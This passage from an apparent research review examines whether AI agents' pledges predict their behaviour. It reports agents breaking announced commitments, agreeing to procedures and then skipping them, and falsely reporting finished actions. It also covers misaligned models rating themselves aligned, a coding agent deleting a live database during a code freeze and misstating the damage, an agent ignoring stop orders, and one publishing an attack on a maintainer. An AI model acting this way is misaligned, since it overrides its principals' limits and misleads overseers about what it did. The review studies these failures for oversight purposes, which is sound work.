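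Priming can't account for this, because no earlier answer was in the context window. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences either. They also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 between preference and refusal. When three of the models refused advice about the entities they liked most, they nearly always said that the choice was a personal one for the user, but they more often said that they had to stay neutral when the refusal concerned the entities they liked least.

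Stated preferences matched behaviour much less closely when the behaviour was less similar to the question. In another test, a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when they liked the entity, by under one percentage point according to the institute's summary. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no link. On complex tasks for agents, preferences made no detectable difference.

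These results fit Ajzen and Fishbein's matching principle well. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, whereas reading a passage carefully is a different action that benefits the same target. The donation result also lacks the comparison that *Strangers to Themselves* added. If all five models like the same charities, one model's preferences might predict another model's advice almost as well as they predict its own. Still, the study shows that a statement can predict behaviour in a fresh session when the two concern nearly the same choice, which is encouraging for pledges about specific acts.

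Models with consistent stated preferences don't always act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, whose stated preferences were coherent enough to predict 94% of further choices between pairs. But it found a gap between those preferences and what the models did when a preferred outcome was used as an incentive. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played games that set a player's own payoff against the interests of others. Their play showed less concern for other people and the environment than their answers to earlier questions had suggested. Their choices in one game were useful for predicting their choices in another.

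Preferences can also affect behaviour that a model describes as neutral. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in a separate context, asked them to choose at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher, yet mostly presented their picks as random.

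Another of their experiments produced something close to a broken pledge. A user asked for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below a threshold and to a bad one if it was above. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6's summarised reasoning included a resolution to ignore the bet and give an honest figure. Despite this, the estimate fell over the next few lines from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the reasoning repeatedly described it as honest. A single run could be a coincidence, but when Betley and colleagues reversed which side of the threshold helped the good cause, most models' estimates shifted accordingly.

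### Models trained to misbehave and then retrained

Some of the best evidence for self-reports comes from models with much larger differences in behaviour, which experimenters can produce by causing emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were, which options the models said they would prefer in hypothetical situations, and how they rated themselves.

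Across 15 models, harmful behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.79 with self-ratings and 0.90 with stated intentions. The models had no examples of the bad behaviour in context. On this evidence, asking a model about itself can reveal that training has gone badly wrong. The correlations are high partly because the models differed so much, and they are weaker evidence of whether self-reports can distinguish between models that differ only slightly.

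The retrained models are the closest thing to a recommitment in these studies. The table gives the averages for the three model sizes trained on trivia. Every measure runs from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Stage | Harmful behaviour | Harmful stated intentions | Self-rating as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

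After retraining, the models' stated intentions were almost back to normal, but their behaviour had recovered less than halfway. Most of the shortfall came from the two smaller models. The largest model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 0.80 to 0.18, which implies that the other two fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56 on average. The smaller models' scores for stated intentions can't have averaged more than about 0.14 after retraining.

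The measures of behaviour and intentions aren't strictly comparable. Vaugrante and colleagues scored behaviour on only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, but measured intentions by having the models choose between two options. The original models scored just 0.07 when their behaviour was scored the same way, so the scoring method can't explain the whole gap. The retrained models returned to good intentions through training rather than argument. If training can restore what a model says before it restores what the model does, there is little reason to expect a change made in conversation to do better.

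Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some misaligned models identify themselves as aligned. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one fitted it better. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet judged by the worst of ten replies, these three gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively.

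The second group were also unlikely to pick their harmful replies as ones they would give. In one test, the insecure-code model was shown one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. A preliminary analysis of the models' activations found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost at right angles, which would allow training to change either the behaviour or the self-assessment without changing the other.

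Even the accurate self-reports may not involve self-knowledge. A model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself misaligned because such a character would say so, without any access to its own tendencies. Weckauff and colleagues raise this possibility and call for more study of the models' internals. A model could likewise state a recommitment because a reformed character would do so.

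The question format also affected the results. When the three models that called themselves aligned rated themselves in several formats, including numerical scales, their scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A monitor that relied on the choice between two descriptions would have passed all three, while the ratings gave at least some warning. Asking a model to rate how likely it is to keep a pledge might similarly reveal more than asking whether it will.

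## Promises made by agents in games and at work

A promise about one particular act is easier to check than a questionnaire answer, because a log can record whether the agent did it. An agent that broke its promise may have already planned to do something else when it promised, or it may have been able to keep the promise but failed to carry it out. The third main explanation is that the promise was impossible to keep, because nothing in the agent's software could do what it described. The experiments below include all three kinds of failure, although few of the promises in them came after an argument.

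### What a diner gains by breaking a promise

In a game, experimenters know exactly what a player gains by breaking its word. One example is the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally and each diner then orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The cheap dish gives $5 of enjoyment and adds $2 to the bill, while the expensive one gives $10 and adds $8. With five diners, the payoff is:

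payoff = enjoyment of one's own dish − total bill / 5

| Orders | Total bill | Payoff for a cheap order | Payoff for an expensive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | $10 | $3.00 | – |
| Four cheap, one expensive | $16 | $1.80 | $6.80 |
| Five expensive | $40 | – | $2.00 |

Suppose all five announce that they will order the cheap dish. A diner who switches to the expensive one gets $5 worth of extra enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so the diner gains $3.80 and costs each of the others $1.20. The gain is the same whatever the others order. But if all five switch, each ends up with a net benefit of $2.00 instead of $3.00.

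*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this game and five others, in groups of three to five players. "Cheap talk" is game theorists' term for non-binding announcements that don't directly affect payoffs. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same situations. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked for its actual choice.

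On average, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (68.2%). The experimenters sorted the broken announcements by who would gain if the other players kept theirs.

| Type of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models took it when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
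| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No better off | 19.3% |

A win-win deviation is possible in the Weakest Link game, where players choose an effort from 0 to 5 and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. If one player has announced 5 and another 2, the first player's extra effort is wasted. Dropping to 2 saves that player $6 without lowering anyone's reward.

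Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises more readily when doing so doesn't hurt the group. The 38.4% figure makes the models look more restrained than they were, because some games offered both a selfish deviation and a win-win one with a higher payoff, and a model that chose the win-win deviation was counted as having passed up the selfish one. In the Diner's Dilemma, where the only profitable deviation is selfish, five of the nine models (GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B) ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one.

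A model that ignored its announcements would have broken 66.7% of them on average, compared with the overall rate of 56.6%. The experimenters gave the models every possible announcement in turn, so such a model would have broken half of them in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini matched this pattern in every game, so its announcements seem to have had no influence on its choices. Overall, the nine models took the announced action only about 10 percentage points more often than they would have if they had ignored their announcements.

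Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken announcements, and most of it showed little or no recognition that the agent was going back on its word. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents pursue payoffs without reflection. This is weak evidence, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and a model has little reason to discuss an announcement it didn't write. Shi and colleagues also expect models that abandon assigned announcements to abandon their own. The opposite is just as plausible, since a model that writes its own announcement can announce what it is going to do.

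### Private plans and public announcements

The same group tested this in a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, before choosing their actions in private. After each round, they learned what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the other players.

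The table covers groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. The last column, calculated from the experimenters' breakdown of the results, gives the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan.

| Model | Fewest announcements broken | Most announcements broken | Already at odds with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) | 65% |
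| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.1% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) | 93% |

In the paper, each model's rate varied by more than 60 points from game to game, so an operator can't use a model's record in one game to judge its promises in another. The paper gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but those two figures come from different models, Claude and Llama.

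Across all games and models, about 79% of the broken announcements were planned deviations in this sense. The procedure may have encouraged them. The first prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The last prompt repeated both the plan and the announcement just before the agent chose, so either could have influenced the choice. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 followed its plan 99.9% of the time and its announcement only 3.3% of the time, even though the prompt had just repeated both.

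In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses $5 unless at least one player volunteers, and those who don't volunteer gain $1 if somebody else does. GPT-5.2's choice matched its announcement 71% of the time and its private plan only 54%. An agent wrote its plan before hearing from anyone, but could see some of the others' promises before making its own. A private plan can therefore be out of date, so it is not always a model's "real" intention.

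Promises could also do harm because other agents relied on them. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, nearly all the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer. With so many offers, volunteering must have looked unnecessary, and every agent lost $5 because nobody did it.

Agents didn't always break their promises selfishly. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents went against their announcements about equally often, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and received $2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and received $2.99 on average. Someone predicting orders from the announcements would have been wrong about nearly every order in both groups, but could have predicted nearly all of them correctly from each model's record in this game alone.

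Agents could also become more honest without behaving any better. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their average payoff stayed at about $2.00, which means they kept ordering the expensive dish but now usually announced it beforehand.

In the Public Goods game, each player starts with five tokens and can put some into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and divide equally. Over the ten rounds, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. The average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can work out how much the agents gave in the end. GPT-5.2's final payoff was 5.03, so it had become honest about contributing almost nothing. Claude's was 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two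 tokens, up from none. A shrinking gap between words and actions can therefore mean that the actions improved or that the promises became less ambitious, so a test of recommitment has to record both the promises and the actions.

Mixing models also led to unequal payoffs. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma averaged $0.82 when it announced first, while the others averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged $0.02, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the other agents' announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. This explanation is incomplete, because two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned $2.85 more than the others did.

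### Accepting a procedure and skipping it

At work, a promise often concerns how an agent will do a task. An auditor might tell an agent to open 50 files one at a time, because processing them in bulk could miss something. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models said about instructions like this with the log of their tool calls:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

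The main experiment tested six models, all much weaker than today's best: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In at least 90% of sessions in the default condition, the models said they would follow the procedure, but none read the files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude agreed to the procedure all ten times and then bypassed it each time.

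Most of the models could have kept this promise, since they complied when the wording changed. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", Claude and GPT-4o-mini read 100% of the files individually, Gemini 93% and Mistral 90%. Llama read 10% and GPT-4o none.

The default result may exaggerate the problem. Shin describes that condition only as "check these files". If the prompt didn't also say clearly to read them one by one, taking a shortcut was reasonable and the surprising part is the verbal agreement. The effect of urgency supports this interpretation. Telling Claude the deadline was tomorrow raised its compliance from 0% to 100%, even though a tight deadline ought to make shortcuts more tempting.

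Compliance also depended heavily on the procedure.

| Procedure | Average compliance | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% in all six |
| Mask personal data before analysing it | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% | 0–100% |
| Report findings after each file | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

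Shin proposes three causes whose effects add up. Developers train models on ratings from people who see the text of the replies but not the tool calls. Models also learn to put the operator's system prompt above a user's instructions, and they take shortcuts when tools offer them.

When Shin removed the batch tool that served as a shortcut in a test of three models, average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, with Claude and GPT-4o-mini at 100% and Llama at 24%. This shows that the models could follow the procedure, but not that they would keep their word when they had a choice. A shortcut can't be the only cause of noncompliance, because the masking task had no batch tool and the models still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

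The idea that models rank a user's instructions too low has less support. An instruction's position, such as the system prompt or the user's message, accounted for 8.9% of the variation in compliance, while its wording accounted for 35.8%.

The explanation based on ratings fits the high score for recording reasons, since a reason appears in the reply and makes it look more thorough. It fits the differences between models less well. Claude complied fully when comparing sources, GPT-4o did so 16% of the time, and three of the others never did. Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text, but it shows only that the gap is possible. Such training can't distinguish a model that promises and complies from one that promises and takes a shortcut, because both write the same words and earn the same reward. Shin assumes, without showing it, that the model will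 take the shortcut. As Shin acknowledges, the argument doesn't cover training that also scores tool calls.

People who saw only the replies could hardly tell which sessions had followed the procedure. Nine raters judged 29 pairs of sessions, and their majority verdict identified none of the 15 compliant ones. Six AI models averaged between 40% and 53% on the same three-way choice, where guessing would give about 33%. This suggests the text contained some clues, although Shin claims that no reader could detect the gap from text alone. The tool log was far more reliable than the text for telling which sessions had complied.

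One of the smaller experiments is close to a recommitment. In sessions where the model had taken the shortcut, Shin sent a single correction partway through. Under the default wording, the model then followed the procedure in all 30 sessions. The correction was still in the context window, so this is evidence of priming within a session. A new session might well start with the shortcut again, because the default failure appeared in all 45 sessions of a further test, whether the randomness setting was zero, moderate or high.

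Shin also trained two small models on examples of the correct procedure. They chose the right tool for 67% of the files but never completed the whole task. A test that stops at the first tool call may therefore count a promise as kept even if the agent doesn't finish what it promised to do.

### A check that every agent passes

Shin's models agreed to nearly everything but often did something else. The agents that Kang and colleagues tested on workplace rules also promised every time, but they broke the policy under pressure in only 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

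Every agent promised, so the promises couldn't distinguish the runs that would comply from those that wouldn't. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is so easy that everyone scores near the top. Commitments scored at least 4 out of 5 in all 5,760 runs, which covered 12 regulated fields, some with the company persona and some without it.

Part of the problem was the question, which the agent had to answer before seeing any particular conflict. Kang and colleagues suggest that asking what the policy requires in the scenario at hand might produce more varied answers, but they did not test this. Ajzen and Fishbein's work on people gives some reason to think a more specific question would help, because questions predicted behaviour much better when they named the act.

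Adding text about the agent's identity and past conduct improved behaviour in only one model. The text combined the company persona with invented memories of three times the agent had resisted pressure to cut corners. It raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2% to 97.1%, with the largest gain (10 points) when someone argued that the rule didn't apply, but made no significant difference to GLM or DeepSeek. The promises were equally strong with and without the text, so an operator would have had to test the agents' decisions to find out which model it helped.

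The experimenters also tried something like a recommitment written in advance for the agent. They added a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. Compliance changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points, with no significant changes. The models were already complying more than 93% of the time, so the note could not have raised compliance much. It may help more when an agent has already drifted.

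### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent can't keep some promises however firmly it is disposed to. If a chatbot without a scheduler says that it will remind someone tomorrow, the software won't run the model again until the user sends another message. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They distinguish three types:

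- **Capability.** The agent has no tool for the act, as when it offers to email a summary but can't send email.
- **Timing.** The act falls at a time when the agent won't be running.
- **Another person.** The agent promises that a colleague will call back, but has no way to pass on the request.

When an agent promises something it has no tool to do, anyone with a list of its tools can tell that the promise will fail, so no follow-up test is needed. Within a single turn, an agent may also promise to act without calling the right tool, even though it has that tool, or report an action it never took, such as "Reminder set".

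In one experiment, four small open models received 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later delivery and memory. The experimenters varied whether the agent had tools for scheduling, memory or passing work to people. When the agent had no tools and the prompt didn't describe what it could do, 45.9% of the small models' replies failed because they made an empty promise or falsely reported a finished action. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of its replies. It mostly avoided failure by telling users that it couldn't do the task or by asking for more information. When a suitable tool was available, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made a promise without calling the tool.

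These rates apply to requests that invite such promises, which seem to be rare in ordinary chats. The team searched two large collections of real conversations and found no such request that passed its review, so it took its requests from voice-assistant commands, customer support and templates it wrote itself. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human labels, and it was more likely to flag an acceptable reply than to miss a failure. The test was lenient in that a reply passed if the agent called the right kind of tool, even if it set the reminder for the wrong day.

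Tang and colleagues tested three remedies. They also counted needless refusals, in which an agent declines something it could have done, since an agent that refuses everything makes no empty promises but is useless.

The simplest remedy is to add a few facts to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. This cut the small models' failures nearly in half when no tool could fulfill the request, mostly because they began to decline, which is the right answer in that situation. When the agent had a scheduler, the usual problem is that it doesn't use it, and the added facts made no difference.

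A second remedy adds a rule to these facts that the agent must either call the right tool or refuse. It removed most of the failures but caused the most needless refusals of the three remedies, perhaps because refusing always satisfies the rule.

The last remedy runs a checker on each reply and rewrites those it flags. It removed more failures than the rule did and led to fewer needless refusals, but it requires an extra pass for each flagged reply. The results may somewhat overstate its advantage, because the experimenters measured failures with the same checker. It is still the most promising of the three, since it can catch a promise before the user relies on it, including one the agent could keep if it called the right tool.

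### Objecting in words while making the call

Agents can also promise not to do something and then do it. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. The 108 requests came in five languages, with and without various kinds of social pressure. Each model had 21 ordinary office tools that it could use properly or improperly, and a separate model judged its final message together with its tool calls.

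The experimenters ran 194,400 trials. In 16,822 of them, the model made a call that could change something and filled in at least one meaningful detail. In about 1,440 of those (8.57%), the model refused or raised an ethical objection and also made a harmful call.

The true number is probably lower, because a human agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's labels for this kind of mismatch in a sample of 83 Portuguese cases. Judges from other companies also found such cases, but their counts differed. Some responses are hard to classify. In one Chinese trial, Llama 3.3 70B set the male-only filter and added that the action might be subject to legal restrictions. The judge counted this as plain compliance, but a stricter reader might call it an objection.

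The 8.57% figure leaves out refusals made without any tool call, so it also doesn't measure how often refusals fail. In about 177,500 trials the model made no substantive call. Even if it refused in words in only half of those, fewer than 2% of all refusals would have come with a harmful call. A refusal was therefore good evidence that the model would not act, much as refusals were in the human studies of health behaviour.

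The rare exceptions matter because they involve real changes to files and systems, and someone who reads only the messages will mistake them for successes. They are also harder to classify than the broken promises in the games. The agents wrote no private plan, and the judge read the final message after all the tool calls, so an objection could have come before the harmful act or after it. An agent that says it will refuse and then acts has broken its word, while one that acts and then expresses concern has misrepresented what it did. The order of the log entries would distinguish the two cases.

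The models took harmful actions in 13.64% of trials with a neutral system prompt, but in 2.76% with a prompt that told them to weigh requests carefully and refuse harmful ones. Good conduct under this prompt didn't always extend to other languages. Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of the English trials and 40.22% of the Hindi ones, so an operator who had tested its refusals only in English would have had little idea how it treated the same requests in Hindi.

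## Reports from deployed systems

*Lumen-bench* logged every trial, so it could count how often an agent objected to a request and carried it out anyway. When a deployed agent breaks a promise to a customer or user, the only public record is often what that person, or the company running the agent, decides to publish. These accounts have no comparison groups, but they follow agents for days or weeks with real customers, files and email, which few of the experiments did.

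### Discounts in an office shop

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and chose the stock and prices itself. Anthropic staff, who were its customers, asked for discounts over the office chat service and often got them. Claudius gave them discount codes, let them apply the codes to prices it had already quoted, and gave away items including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

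One employee asked why the shop offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

This case has the full sequence of argument, pledge and later conduct, which is rare even in experiments. Anthropic does not report whether the plan was still in the agent's context window when the next customer asked for a discount. The shop's full history was too long for the window, so Claudius had a tool for keeping notes, and it may not have saved the plan or looked it up. It may also have had the plan in context and agreed to a new request anyway. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, the same tendency may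 have produced both the pledge and the return to discounts, since the employee who argued against discounts was also a customer.

Another correction lasted longer. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave staff this explanation, returned to normal and stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know how it recovered, so the false explanation may or may not have helped. A model can therefore stop making a mistake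 after explaining it completely wrongly.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it had changed the model, the instructions and the tools. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%.

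After Cash started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost all the revenue from those sales. Anyone checking whether a promise to stop giving discounts had been kept would have needed to look at refunds and credits too.

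Anthropic gives more credit to the required research than to the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Better prompts also helped to reduce unwise discounts. The staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, and fewer requests would lead to fewer discounts regardless of what the agent had promised. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed. Anthropic invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who had not tired of asking, to test the setups from both phases, and they found ways to get goods for free.

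### A code freeze broken twice

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, his project's instruction file, replit.md, told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes.

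Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the eighth day of the project, Lemkin had seen the agent make unwanted changes and invent data. He had it write an apology email, which he thought contained lies or half-truths. On the ninth day, he discovered that it had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives.

The agent, which apparently ran on Claude Sonnet 4, admitted breaking the rule in replit.md. It said it had run a database command without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". When Lemkin asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it answered 95. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he did. This error is a reason to doubt the agent's explanation about panic, which Lemkin could not check.

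The agent cited the rule after the deletion, so it could read the file by then. It could have opened the file only to answer Lemkin's question, in which case the rule may not have been in its context window when it ran the command. But a rule in a project file is harder to lose than an instruction given once in chat, and the freeze was a second barrier. It is more likely that the agent had the rule and didn't follow it.

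Lemkin went back to work with the agent on 19 July. The next day he tried to impose another freeze and wrote that there was no way to enforce one. According to his post, the agent broke the new freeze seconds later. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces this sequence, which is the closest the case comes to a relapse test. However, in the messages these outlets quote, the agent admits fault but doesn't promise to stop. The second violation shows that a frank admission did not prevent another violation two days later, but the outlets don't report whether that admission was still in the conversation for the agent to read.

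Replit responded with measures that did not rely on what the agent said it would do. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating development databases from those used by live apps, improving its recovery tools and building a planning-only mode for the agent. With separate databases, an agent that breaks a freeze while working on the development copy can still ruin that copy, but it cannot reach the live data.

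### An instruction missing from the summary

Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue's OpenClaw agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Yue says compaction then removed her instruction to wait. According to VelvetShark's guide to the agent's memory, that instruction was vulnerable because she had given it in chat and never saved it to a file. Lemkin's agent, however, broke his rule even though it was in a file.

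Yue was not sure that compaction was the whole explanation. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She told another user she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. An instruction left in those files could have outlasted the one in the chat.

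Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. In the screenshot that Willison reproduces, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and had sent two more orders to stop by 6:03. These were new messages, so an earlier summary can't have left them out. But the screenshot doesn't show whether the software passed them to the model while the agent was still running commands. The model may have read the orders and carried on, or not received them in time.

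The agent's later statement that it remembered the instruction doesn't show that it could read the instruction when it acted. If compaction had removed the instruction, Yue's question could have put it back into the conversation, and the agent could then have described it truthfully. An operator who took the statement literally would conclude that the agent had knowingly disobeyed and might try to make it more obedient, but if Yue's explanation is right, the fault lay in how the software had stored the instruction.

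The agent saved its new rule in a file called MEMORY.md, where compaction of the chat would not erase it. That was all it did, although VelvetShark writes that "The agent fixed itself". Neither VelvetShark nor Windows Central reports what happened when the agent next sorted a large inbox, so there is no public test of this pledge, the best known of the four cases.

### An apology without a second attack

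Also in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post attacking him. Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

After people objected, the agent published a second post, which heise's *WTF* quotes. The agent wrote that it had crossed a line and would apologise, read projects' guidelines more carefully before contributing, and focus its responses on the work, not the people. Two of these promises are specific enough to check against later behaviour.

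The agent stayed active for about six days after the attack and continued to submit code to other projects, so it probably had more chances to quarrel with maintainers. Shambaugh reports no other attacks, so the agent appears to have kept its promise not to make its disputes personal. Shambaugh does not report whether the agent read the guidelines more carefully. The original attack stayed online after the apology.

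The apology may have had little to do with this. When the agent told its anonymous operator about the criticism, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The Shamblog also quotes a comment in which the agent mentioned guidance it had received after the incident to work out issues with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguments. Either instruction could have prevented another attack without any pledge. Shambaugh also describes only one attack, and if the agent rarely did such things, six days without another would be unsurprising.

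The model that apologised may not have been the one that behaved well afterwards, because the operator had switched between several models from different companies. If a switch came after the apology, the later model had not made the promise and could have learned of it only from text, such as a saved file or the agent's own blog.

According to the agent's main file, SOUL.md, the agent would start each session fresh and its files were its memory. The version the operator published includes the line "Don't stand down" and contains nothing about guidelines or keeping to the work. If the agent was still using that version after the apology, its promise was not in the file. The same version does include a rule against being unpleasant to people (in cruder words), under the heading "The Only Real Rule". If that rule was there before the attack, it is another rule in a file that did not prevent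 what it prohibited, perhaps because other lines encouraged the agent to have strong opinions and push back.

The authorship of the posts is also in some doubt. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. In either of the last two cases, the episode would be poor evidence of whether a model's apology predicts its later behaviour.

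### Kept promises are rarely news

Lemkin kept using Replit, and his later account is one of the few reports of instructions carrying over. In a SaaStr post about his first 125 days, he wrote that the agent now knew his company's coding style, preferences and way of handling user data across more than ten apps. He compared it to an engineer who had been on the team for months.

This is encouraging, but it differs from keeping to a code freeze. An agent can often pick up a company's style from the code it is editing, even without a saved note, and following that style rarely conflicts with finishing the task. A freeze forbids the work the agent is there to do. Lemkin also gives only his overall impression, not a count of how often the agent departed from his preferences.

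Public collections of AI incidents are also a poor source of promises that held. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) appears in a monitor that lists incidents and hazards, which would exclude an agent that asks before it deletes anything. Yue's agent had apparently asked first for weeks, and the public learned this only because she explained why she had trusted it with her real inbox.

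For this reason, counting such reports can't show how often agents break their promises. Ten published failures might come from a hundred sessions or from ten million. Calculating a rate would require the logs of every session in which an agent accepted a rule like Yue's or Lemkin's, including the uneventful ones. Calculating the predictive lift would also require logs of sessions in which the agent made no promise.
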